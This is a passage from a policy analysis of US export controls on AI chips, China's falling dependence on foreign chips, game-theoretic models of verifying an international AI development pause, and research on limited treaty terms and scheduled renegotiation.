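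Meanwhile Washington worked to close other routes. Guidance of May 31 confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department issued the rule on overseas data centres, which also adds licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Companies that rent restricted chips to Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut those customers off.

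These decisions change China's measured dependence even when its factories' output stays the same. Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44 percent lower than a year earlier. If they had held steady, Huawei's share would have been about 23 percent instead of 28, with the same output.

It is less clear whether the controls also make Chinese factories grow faster. Chan thinks they slow China now but speed up its chip industry in the longer run. Anthropic sees little evidence of this and points out that Beijing's main chip programmes began before the controls. The H200 episode suggests that selling more chips would not restore the old dependence. McGuire had argued that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get a better chip, but when the H200 went on sale, Beijing still rationed it.

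Rhodium Group also noted that if Washington sells China better chips whenever Chinese ones improve, Beijing has more reason to improve its own, because it gets both better domestic chips and better American ones. A treaty formula that raised China's cap as its output grew would create a similar incentive.

### What a treaty could measure

Market researchers already track the domestic share of new chips, which is the easiest measure to get and reacts within months. Under a treaty, American firms could also report their sales, and inspectors could count chips at the factories in China. But the result depends heavily on whether the share is measured in chips or in compute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC didn't specify which products made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. If they were all H20s,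 Huawei supplied about three-quarters of the compute that the two companies shipped. If they were all B300s, which have roughly 20 times the H20's processing power, Huawei supplied about an eighth. China could also inflate the share by calling a chip domestic when its die came from TSMC and its memory from Korea, or by leaving out smuggled chips.

The domestic share of installed compute is a poor guide to bargaining power because it changes slowly. Foreign chips keep running after the supplier stops selling, so a state with 3 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips that began making 1 million a year would still have only a 50 percent domestic share after three years, though it might no longer need to import anything. Inspectors could check the share at data centres, and a cap on stocks would require those visits anyway, but they could miss hidden chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)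 reports that SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If an H100 with its server and cooling takes about 1.4 kilowatts, that is over a million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in all of 2026. China would have reason to hide these chips, because declaring them would reveal the smuggling and use up part of its cap. The parties would also have to decide whose total includes chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

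Self-sufficiency in chip-making tools is the best indicator of future dependence, because it determines whether a state could replace or expand its factories after a cutoff. The parties would have to assess each production step separately. An average across tools would mislead, because a factory that lacks one essential machine can't run even if it has all the others. Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking chips illustrates how much access varies. The United States restricts exports of Lam Research's etching machines, but Tokyo Electron can still sell similar ones to China, and the main makers of bonding machines are free to sell there too. Besi, a Dutch firm that leads in one type of bonder, made 45 percent of its sales in China in late 2025, up from about 27 percent early that year.

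Toolmakers' sales and service records could support such a measure, if the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to share them. Checking China's own tools would require access to factories, which Beijing would probably resist. Beijing could understate its progress by keeping a prototype secret, or overstate it by relabelling foreign parts. A stockpile of spare parts could also make a dependent factory look independent for years.

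The bargaining models depend on a state's outside option, which none of these shares quite measures. The closest practical measure is how much compute China could add in a year if all foreign supply stopped. Based on the memory figures above, Huawei could add at most about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and fewer if some of those chips contain foreign dies. To check this figure, inspectors would have to open chips as well as count them.

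### Three paths to 2030

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different kinds of independence. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, which is a forecast of sales. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, but that is a much harder test. Under a compute agreement, the test would be whether China could make enough chips to fill its cap. The last column below uses the invented cap of 3 million H100-equivalents for state B.

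| Path | Huawei's yearly output, in H100-equivalents | Basis | When one year's output could fill the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | About 1 million in 2028, and no more in 2030 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 with only Chinese HBM, assuming that memory makers then stop expanding | After 2030 |
| Middle | About 1 million in 2028, then 7 to 10 million in 2030 | The same estimate, followed by the tenfold growth in CXMT's HBM capacity from 2026 to 2030 that Epoch AI considers reasonable | About 2029 |
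| Fast | About 2 million in 2027, then 12 to 18 million in 2030 | McGuire's aggressive assumption of 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, then Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 | About 2028 |

The middle figure for 2030 scales down Epoch AI's optimistic case, which assumes 18 times the 2026 memory capacity, in proportion to the smaller memory growth assumed here. The dates in the last column assume steady growth between the years given. The slow path is most likely if the United States and its allies stop selling and servicing memory and chip-making equipment. The fast path would need far more memory in 2027 than Epoch AI expects China to make, so Huawei would have to use slower memory in most of its chips or smuggle HBM on a large scale. Smuggled HBM would raise chip output but would not reduce China's dependence.

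Even on the fast path, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China could therefore fill a cap of 3 million from its own factories and still be far behind in a race without a cap. The lower the cap, the sooner the United States loses the ability to enforce it by withholding chips, although China would still have a strong reason to fear such a race.

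## How growing compute shortens the time to answer a secret breach

When a supplier can no longer enforce a cap by withholding chips, it has to detect a breach and respond before the violator gains an advantage from it. The time it has to do this is its response window. Arms controllers have long treated that time as part of verification. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gave three tests of whether the United States can effectively verify a treaty, including whether it could remedy a violation soon enough to reverse the damage.

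Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how much time there is to answer a secret breach if two rivals agree to stop advancing their AI but keep adding compute. That time shrinks even if both sides comply and the gap between their best systems stays the same. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The model covers a pause in development and leaves out caps on chips. But the time shrinks because compute grows, and a dependent state's compute grows as its chip industry does.

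### Why the follower catches up faster

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and the follower is six months behind. Compute doubles every six months in both countries. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its pace. Each country's research capacity therefore doubles once a year.

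The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Let a be the follower's own research per month, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (unrelated to Powell's discount factor). If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. With a constant a, the follower catches up after

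(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Suppose the gap is 30 units, the follower's own research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. In the first month, diffusion supplies 3.9 units, so the follower gains 4.9 units in total. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months, compared with about six at that initial speed, because there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer. The last stretch depends almost entirely on its own slow research.

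If both countries comply with a pause for a year, the gap is still 30 units and diffusion still closes 13 percent of it a month, but the follower's research capacity has doubled. A secret programme starting then would add 2 units a month and catch up in a little over 8 months. One starting after two years would add 4 units a month and catch up in a little over 5 months. In Gan's full model, where compute also grows during the catch-up and better AI speeds up research, catching up takes 12 months from the start of the pause, 8.61 months from month 12 and 5.74 months from month 24.

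A detection rule that works on the first day of the pause therefore fails later. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breach within a year. If the follower breaches in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the requirement, but the follower passed the leader's frozen systems more than a month before the breach was found.

### How much monitoring deters a breach, and what it may cost

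Catching a breach in time matters only if the prospect of being caught deters states from trying. Gan gives each state four possible payoffs, ranked T > C > R > S: T if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, C if both pause, R if both race, and S if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. Each state would therefore like to cheat if its rival won't respond, but both prefer a pause to a race.

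In the baseline, survival is worth 1 to each state and strategic control is worth another 4. The two states share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Active development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
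- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month while a secret programme is running. Let w be the response window in months. The chance that inspectors find the programme within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other state restarts its own programme and the cheater gets R. If they don't, the cheater gets T. A state complies when the gamble is worth no more than C:

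e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the minimum monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breach is compared with cooperation. In the baseline it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring also has a maximum. Each state pays η for each unit of m, and it will not sign unless C − ηm is at least R, its payoff from a race. So

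m ≤ (C − R)/η

With η set at 27, this is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can work only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's window is its catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart, which is zero in the baseline. This window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

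| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Average time to find a breach (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Do both states still gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
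| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 | No, since a race pays 1.00 |

At the deterrence threshold in this table, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a cheater has a lot to lose. But a government that doubts its rival will calculate this way would want better odds. To catch a breach within the first window nine times out of ten, the two states would need about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times the highest rate they would pay for. At that highest rate, the chance at the start of the pause is just under half.

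### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Catch-up time the agreement needs (months) | Last month in which it can hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
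| Both states do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out the agreement from the first day, because it would then need a window of almost 14 months and the follower's window is only 12. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit at month 31.8 is set by the end of the pause, which Gan assumes lasts 36 months. From month 31.8 on, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

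Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. A leader that spent two months debating the evidence and reassembling its research teams would lose about eight of the 18.9 months. Responding fast enough would be demanding, and Ifft judges that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

The safety research in the last row changes the payoffs but not the follower's catch-up time. The treaty requires the follower to do as much of this research as the leader, and inspectors verify this along with the pause. The research makes the pause less dangerous, so C rises while T, R and S stay the same. Cheating is then less tempting, and the states will pay more for monitoring.

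### A follower with its own chips

Gan's baseline follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and its own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Other cases in the paper give the follower more research capacity and less diffusion, while keeping it six months behind. When diffusion's share falls to 61 percent, the follower would need 9.1 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the agreement can hold until month 8. When the share falls to 41 percent, the follower would need 7.6 months, and the agreement can hold until month 2.5.

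In the case closest to full chip independence, the follower has as much compute as the leader, is still six months behind, and learns nothing by diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. At the baseline monitoring cost, the two states never reach an agreement. At half that cost they can, because the critical window falls to 3.45 months, below the follower's 4.4 months. But Gan's formula for this case implies that the agreement would last only about five months. Growing compute speeds up a follower's own research but not diffusion, so an independent follower's window also shrinks faster. By month 24 it is 1.2 months, and monitoring would have to cost less than a fifth of the baseline for the agreement to last that long.

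China may already be closer to these cases than the baseline suggests. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China pause, puts pre-deal shares of world compute at 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If Chinese researchers used compute as productively as American ones, China could close a six-month gap with a tenth of American compute in about 11 months without any diffusion, and sooner with it. On the baseline payoffs, such an agreement could hold until month 11 at the latest.

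Chip independence could also help an agreement hold. Gan assumes that the two states would share control equally after a race. If the leader would get 60 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.9. If the follower would get 55 percent, it can hold until month 25.7. A follower with its own chips would presumably do better in a race, which makes racing a worse fallback for the leader and raises what the follower gets from a pause. Gan doesn't link this effect to the shorter window for answering a breach. In these examples the shorter window matters more, because a follower expecting 55 percent still needs a window of 5.4 months, and a follower with the leader's compute leaves only 4.4 months.

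### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The results depend heavily on them. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those implied by the model's own scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause and 80 percent with a race. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart has no deterrent effect. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the estimated risk from one country developing at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the agreement can hold for about three days.

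The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, calls the deterrent effect of its own safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. That is a reason to be cautious about the decimals in Gan's tables. The direction of the result is more reliable, because in every case where there is a window to respond, it is shorter at month 24 than at the start.

The speed of the decline depends on how fast compute grows, and Gan's assumed doubling time of six months may be too short. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Plan A's supplement, which Forethought quotes, projects that the world's compute will grow about fivefold a year until 2033, slightly faster than Gan assumes, but only 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034. At the middle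 of that range, compute would double every 18 months. By rough scaling, that would move Gan's date from 19 months to four or five years. The five-year pause that Gan set out to test runs from 2035 to 2040, so the decline may be much slower under the plan than in Gan's model.

Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them as estimates. The 81 percent share for diffusion follows from those two numbers, and nobody has measured it.

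The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen systems. But in Gan's own simulation, even when the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because it restarts with far more research capacity. The follower's breach therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it for a cyberattack.

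When two states have equal compute and equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. In the main example, Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months, but the leader can also cheat, and its compute is growing too. If 12 months of progress would be decisive for the leader, its window becomes the shorter one, and the date until which the agreement can hold moves up to month 12.4.

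Even when monitoring is affordable, both sides may race. A state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both have signed. The model also assumes that findings are public and always true. Its monitoring cost, η, counts only resources and leaves out the risk of exposing military secrets, which could lead a government to refuse inspections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that some agreements would need major investment.

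### Writing a shrinking window into a treaty

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for tying inspections to the speed of a breach. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that the time inspectors need to detect a diversion should roughly match the time a state needs to turn the diverted material into parts for a bomb. That conversion time changes little from year to year, but an AI agreement would have to re-estimate the follower's catch-up time at every review and shorten the detection deadline to match.

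Inspections would have to increase too. In Gan's baseline, the monitoring needed to deter a breach at month 18 is almost 70 percent more intense than at the start. Requiring that level from the first day would use up nearly all the gains from cooperation, so scheduling the increases makes more sense. Leaving them to later negotiation is risky because a state that wanted room to cheat could block them.

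A shorter pause would also help, since a breach can't succeed if the leader restarts before the follower catches up. With a pause of just under 26 months, the time remaining would drop below the follower's catch-up time at month 18.9, just as monitoring became too expensive, so the agreement would hold for its whole length. Gan doesn't work out this case, and the model's payoffs don't cover a breach cut short by a scheduled restart, so the 26-month figure is only a guide.

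The most direct remedy is to stop compute from growing, which Forethought proposes as an alternative to Plan A. States would ban new compute and new chip factories, and raise AI capability slowly through better software. Forethought concedes that progress through hardware is probably safer, because large models can do their reasoning in readable text, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. But states could switch to hardware growth later if they had to, while few governments would agree to destroy data centres they had already built.

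A cap on chips keeps the window for answering a secret breach from shrinking, as long as the cap stays fixed and both sides obey it. Raising the cap shortens the window. Suppose, for illustration, that state A is limited to 10 million H100-equivalents and state B to 3 million, and that both pause development with B six months behind. Gan's equations, without diffusion and with compute held constant, give B a catch-up time of about 9.3 months. If a renegotiation raised B's limit to 6 million, the catch-up time would fall to about 6.5 months, below the critical window of 6.89 months. Raising B's limit to keep it in the agreement would therefore make the agreement too expensive to monitor, unless inspections had become cheaper in the meantime.

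Lowering A's limit to 5 million would improve B's relative position just as much, and B would still need 9.3 months to reach A's frozen systems. But A would then have to answer a breach with half the compute.

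## Limited terms and scheduled renegotiation

Changing either state's limit makes a secret breach harder to answer, but leaving the limits unchanged eventually drives state B out of the agreement. The drafters should therefore decide how often to reopen the terms based on how much of the future they can predict.

Political scientists have studied this choice since about 2001 as "rational design". In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that states shape institutions to serve their own goals, so treaties differ because the problems behind them differ. Their 16 conjectures link those problems to five features of an institution: who may join, what it covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls it and how flexible it is. They expect states to build in more flexibility when the future is less certain and when dividing the gains is more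 contentious, and less when many states take part, because renegotiation is then harder.

They also distinguish clauses for exceptional cases from clauses that change the institution itself. An escape clause lets a state cope with a sudden surge of steel imports, for example, but leaves the trade rules intact. Scheduled renegotiation and sunset clauses reopen the rules. If B permanently outgrows its cap, an escape clause would give it only temporary relief.

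### What states learn from an agreement

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, formally modeled why states facing uncertainty limit a treaty's term. Her two states know the total gain from an agreement but not how it will be divided between them. Suppose they invest equally in a joint research venture worth $25 billion, so each expects $12.5 billion. They cannot know in advance whose industries will make better use of the new technology. If state 1's national income is then $1.05 trillion instead of the expected $1 trillion, the cause may be the venture or a large harvest from good weather.

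Let g be the total gain, m the share that state 1 expects, and e the difference between its real share and m. Chance fixes e once, when the states sign. Their incomes also vary in every period for reasons unrelated to the agreement, by u₁ and u₂, which average zero. Koremenos calls this variation noise. On top of their usual incomes, the states receive

State 1: m + e + u₁

State 2: g − (m + e) + u₂

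The states want to know e but see only the totals. They can learn little from a single period if the noise is large, but over many periods the noise averages out.

The states first bargain over m, then choose between one agreement that covers both of the model's periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. After the first period they update their beliefs about e. If they renegotiate, they change the terms so that each state again expects its original share. In the research venture, state 1 would take over more of the investment if its industries had gained more than expected. Renegotiating and breaking the agreement both have a cost.

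Koremenos assumes the states are risk-averse, so a loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps. Before signing, neither state knows which of them e will favour, so a promise to correct the terms later works as insurance for both.

In her simulations, each state has a usual income of 20, and the agreement brings 8, of which each expects 4. The agreement's shift of income from state 2 to state 1 (e) and the effects of luck on each state's income (u₁ and u₂) can each be −2, 0 or 2. Suppose that after one period state 1 has 26 and state 2 has 22. Either the agreement shifted 2 to state 1 and neither state had good or bad luck, or the agreement was even, state 1 was lucky and state 2 was unlucky. If −2, 0 and 2 have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent for all three quantities, the chance that the agreement is responsible is 57 percent. States that corrected the terms on this evidence would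 often compensate state 2 for bad luck. If luck varies less, with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent for u₁ and u₂, the chance rises to 98 percent.

Renegotiation is worth more when the division of the gains is more uncertain, and less when noise hides that division. In the simulations, states switch from a single long agreement to a renegotiated one as the division becomes more variable, and switch back as noise grows. When Koremenos extends the model beyond two periods, more noise also makes the best date for renegotiation later.

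In these simulations, having an agreement matters more than the length of its term. Each state's expected utility is between 5.40 and 5.44 under either kind of agreement, and between 5.1 and 5.2 without one. Negotiators would lose much more by deadlocking over the term than by settling on a slightly wrong one. A badly wrong term is more dangerous, because it can lead states to break the agreement or never sign it.

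### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term

Koremenos applies the model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised help with civilian nuclear energy and progress on arms control. As late as 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted the text, wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy refused.

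States without nuclear weapons hesitated to accept a treaty with no end date. They didn't know whether the nuclear powers would disarm, which other states would join, or whether suppliers of nuclear fuel would use it as political leverage. Japan's nuclear industry worried that inspections would force it to shut down plants. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, told the negotiators that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". The drafters replied that a fixed end date would push states to obtain weapons before it arrived.

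Caracciolo proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every party that didn't give notice six months before the end. The American and Soviet drafters kept the fixed first term but dropped each party's option to leave when it ended. Under their text, a conference would meet after 25 years and decide for all parties whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The parties reviewed the treaty every five years until then, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

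Koremenos attributes the disagreement to the size of the possible losses. The nuclear powers had little to lose from the treaty, whereas a state that gave up the weapons could lose a great deal if others kept or acquired them. She also finds signs of learning. The 1980 review conference ended without a final document because the parties disagreed about how the promises on technology and arms control were working. By 1985 the United States could list 111 technical assistance projects it had funded for developing countries in the treaty, and by the end of the first term civilian nuclear trade was flourishing under inspection.

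The case makes the model plausible but can't test it, as Koremenos acknowledges, because one treaty can't show that more uncertainty produces shorter terms. The Cold War also ended during the 25 years, so the parties that made the treaty permanent were judging a different bargain.

### How common limited terms are

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the theory more broadly on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States chose limited terms more often when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms cost more.

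Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that the typical agreement in a random sample of 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004 has a limited term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic agreements have one. The average agreement also has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, according to the book's first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*. One team of coders judged the problem that each agreement addressed, and another recorded its clauses, so neither could fit its judgements to the other's. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that the coders found high uncertainty behind 60 percent of the agreements.

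Many limited-term agreements belong to a series. The United States made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and tallow, and some of the later ones left out tobacco and tallow. The cooperation continued even though each agreement was temporary. Koremenos also mentions that the superpowers made serious arms control commitments for limited periods. Still, negotiators can't use a count that gives a food sale the same weight as an arms treaty to decide how long a cap on a rival's chips should last.

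Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, objects that research on rational design relies heavily on finished institutions as evidence. Negotiators might choose a limited term because they fear an uncertain future or because a legislature wants a second vote. The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks partly answers this objection, because the delegates gave uncertainty as their reason for wanting a limited term. Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, argues that a theory that explains past choices isn't by itself a guide to what designers should choose next, because the future need not resemble the past.

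Copelovitch and Putnam, in *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*, argue that existing treaties and institutions also significantly influence how long new agreements last. One reason may be that two governments with a long record of joint treaties can use it to judge each other's reliability, and can retaliate in one area for a breach in another. The United States and China have almost no such record on AI, which would favour a short first term even if they agreed about the future of chips.

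A fixed renegotiation date may also come at the wrong time. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one state that invest in the other. They found that states renegotiate after learning what their commitments mean in practice, typically when a foreign investor takes them to arbitration. This supports Koremenos's view that experience leads states to revise their agreements, but arbitration cases can arise at any time. A compute agreement with a review every four years may therefore need a way to call one early, for example if China began making its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

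### Shorter terms and the first bargain

A limited term can help even if nobody is uncertain about the future, because it lowers the stakes of the opening negotiation. Theorists had long argued that states keep their promises when they expect to deal with each other for years, since a cheat has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation as a bargaining phase, in which states settle on a particular deal, followed by an enforcement phase, in which each side is tempted to cheat. A longer horizon makes enforcement easier, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so states may delay agreement in the hope of getting them.

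In the 100-a-year example, suppose the supplier offers the even split of 65 and 35 in year 0, and the dependent state holds out for 40. The dependent state loses 15 for each year without an agreement, because it gets 20 alone instead of 35. If it wins, it gains 5 a year, so it needs three years to recover one year's loss. It can therefore gain by holding out under a ten-year deal but not under a two-year deal.

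Koremenos and colleagues suggest that a series of shorter agreements avoids the problem. The states still expect a long relationship, which supports enforcement, but each negotiation settles less. Koremenos adds that this works only if renewal is likely enough. She also notes that Fearon's result holds in a model where each side waits for the other to give in, but not in a standard model of alternating offers.

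Limited terms will not shorten the bargaining if the first split becomes the starting point for every later one, because the negotiators will in effect be bargaining over the whole series. Each renewal also gives a state the chance to block the agreement until it gets a larger share. This risk grows with the number of parties. Koremenos and colleagues observe that commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. The United States and China could reopen a two-party agreement fairly easily, but each review would be harder if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had to consent.

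### When both sides know who is gaining strength

Falling chip dependence doesn't fit the learning model exactly. In the model, neither state knows whom the agreement will favour, and Koremenos holds their bargaining power constant. With chips, both governments know that China's position is improving but are uncertain how fast.

In Koremenos's model, renegotiation restores the original division, so both states want to agree to it in advance. Koremenos also considers the case where the state that gained more than expected becomes a stronger bargainer. If state 1 turned out to be getting 6 of the 8 and state 2 only 2, renegotiation with equal power would return them to 4 each. But if state 1 could now insist on 5, state 2 would recover only 1 of the 2 it had lost. Renegotiation would then be worth less as insurance, so risk-averse states would choose it in fewer cases.

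When the decline in dependence is known in advance, renegotiation does not insure the supplier against it. The supplier's share shrinks at every review, falling from 65 to 23 in the even-split case. The supplier has reason to accept reviews only because the dependent state would otherwise leave.

Forecasts of Huawei's output to 2030 differ too widely for the states to safely list each year's shares in the treaty when they sign it. If the trend were perfectly predictable, they could do so and skip the reviews. The treaty can still state the direction of the change from the start, but the uncertain pace gives the states a reason to meet again.

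*Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos, 2002) presents a theory of limited terms for states that expect their relative strength to change, with the coffee trade as its case. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave exporting countries quotas to raise and steady the price, and importing countries enforced them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Both groups could accept the quotas because they would last only a few years. The members changed the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

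The coffee agreement is encouraging because Brazil, an established producer, repeatedly accepted a smaller share to keep it going. But Brazil gave up only about a fifth of its share in 21 years, while the supplier in the even-split example gives up almost two-thirds in 14. The coffee exporters also had customers who enforced the limits, and the United States and China have no equivalent. The United States took part in the coffee agreement because it feared that unstable prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused an indefinite commitment. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, conclude that the agreement adjusted to changes in its environment but eventually failed because its membership was incomplete and its members' aims conflicted.

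Some of Koremenos's results apply to chips. Noisy data are a reason not to meet too often, and China's measured dependence changes with trade policy as well as with its factories. Negotiators who met soon after a drop in Nvidia's shipments could mistake a sales ban for industrial progress. Rivalry favors more frequent meetings, because states that care about their position relative to each other suffer more from a lopsided result. Koremenos therefore expects them to choose renegotiation in more cases.

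The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a fixed first term, followed by one decision on how long to extend it. This design suits one-time uncertainty that experience can resolve, but chip output will keep changing. For repeated shocks, Koremenos points to a series of limited agreements, such as those among the finance ministers of the five leading industrial economies. If many states take part and renegotiation becomes too burdensome, they can give an institution such as the International Monetary Fund the power to adjust the terms.

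### How far apart the reviews can be

The 100-a-year example sets an upper limit on how long a fixed split can last. In year t the supplier could get 50 − 2t on its own, so the most it would give the dependent state is the remaining 50 + 2t. After another s years the dependent state could get 20 + 4(t + s) on its own. It stays as long as

20 + 4(t + s) ≤ 50 + 2t

which means that s can be at most (30 − 2t)/4. The top of this fraction is the surplus in the year of signing, and the bottom is the yearly rise in the dependent state's outside option. A deal struck at the start lasts at most 7.5 years. One struck in year 5 lasts at most five years, and one struck in year 9 at most three. The reviews have to come closer together as the surplus shrinks.

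Those are the longest possible terms, and they require the supplier to hand over the entire surplus at each signing. If it hands over half, the terms are half as long, 3.75 years at the start and 1.5 years in year 9. The table shows this in whole years. The states fix a new split at each review and meet again just before the dependent state would do better alone.

| Part of the surplus that the dependent state gets at each signing | Years in which the states must meet again | Supplier's total over 15 years | Dependent state's total |
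| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 2, 4, 6, 8, then every year to 14 | 734 | 766 |
| Half | 4, 7, 10, 12, 13, 14 | 699 | 801 |
| All | 8, 12, 14 | 610 | 890 |

A supplier that concedes a quarter collects 124 more than one that concedes everything, but it needs ten reviews instead of three, so the advantage disappears if each extra review costs it more than about 18. Longer intervals also help the supplier when the rule for dividing the surplus stays the same. With an even split, it gets 699 from the six reviews in the table, compared with 660 from yearly renegotiation, because its share stays fixed between reviews while its rival grows. A supplier that could hold its outside option at 50 by refusing would collect 750, so it would reject all three arrangements.

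How long a split lasts depends as much on how fast the dependent state's outside option grows as on how generous the split is. If the outside option rose by 6 a year instead of 4, an even split signed in year 0 would last 2.5 years instead of 3.75. If it rose by 2, the split would last 7.5 years. Drafters who timed the first review for the expected pace would meet more than a year too late in the fast case. They would do better to plan for the fastest plausible pace and accept that some reviews will change nothing, since an unnecessary meeting usually does less harm than an exit. Either side could use such a meeting to reopen settled points. Keeping the existing limits in force if the talks fail would reduce that risk, but it would also let the supplier stall. A date known years ahead also gives both states time to build up before it.

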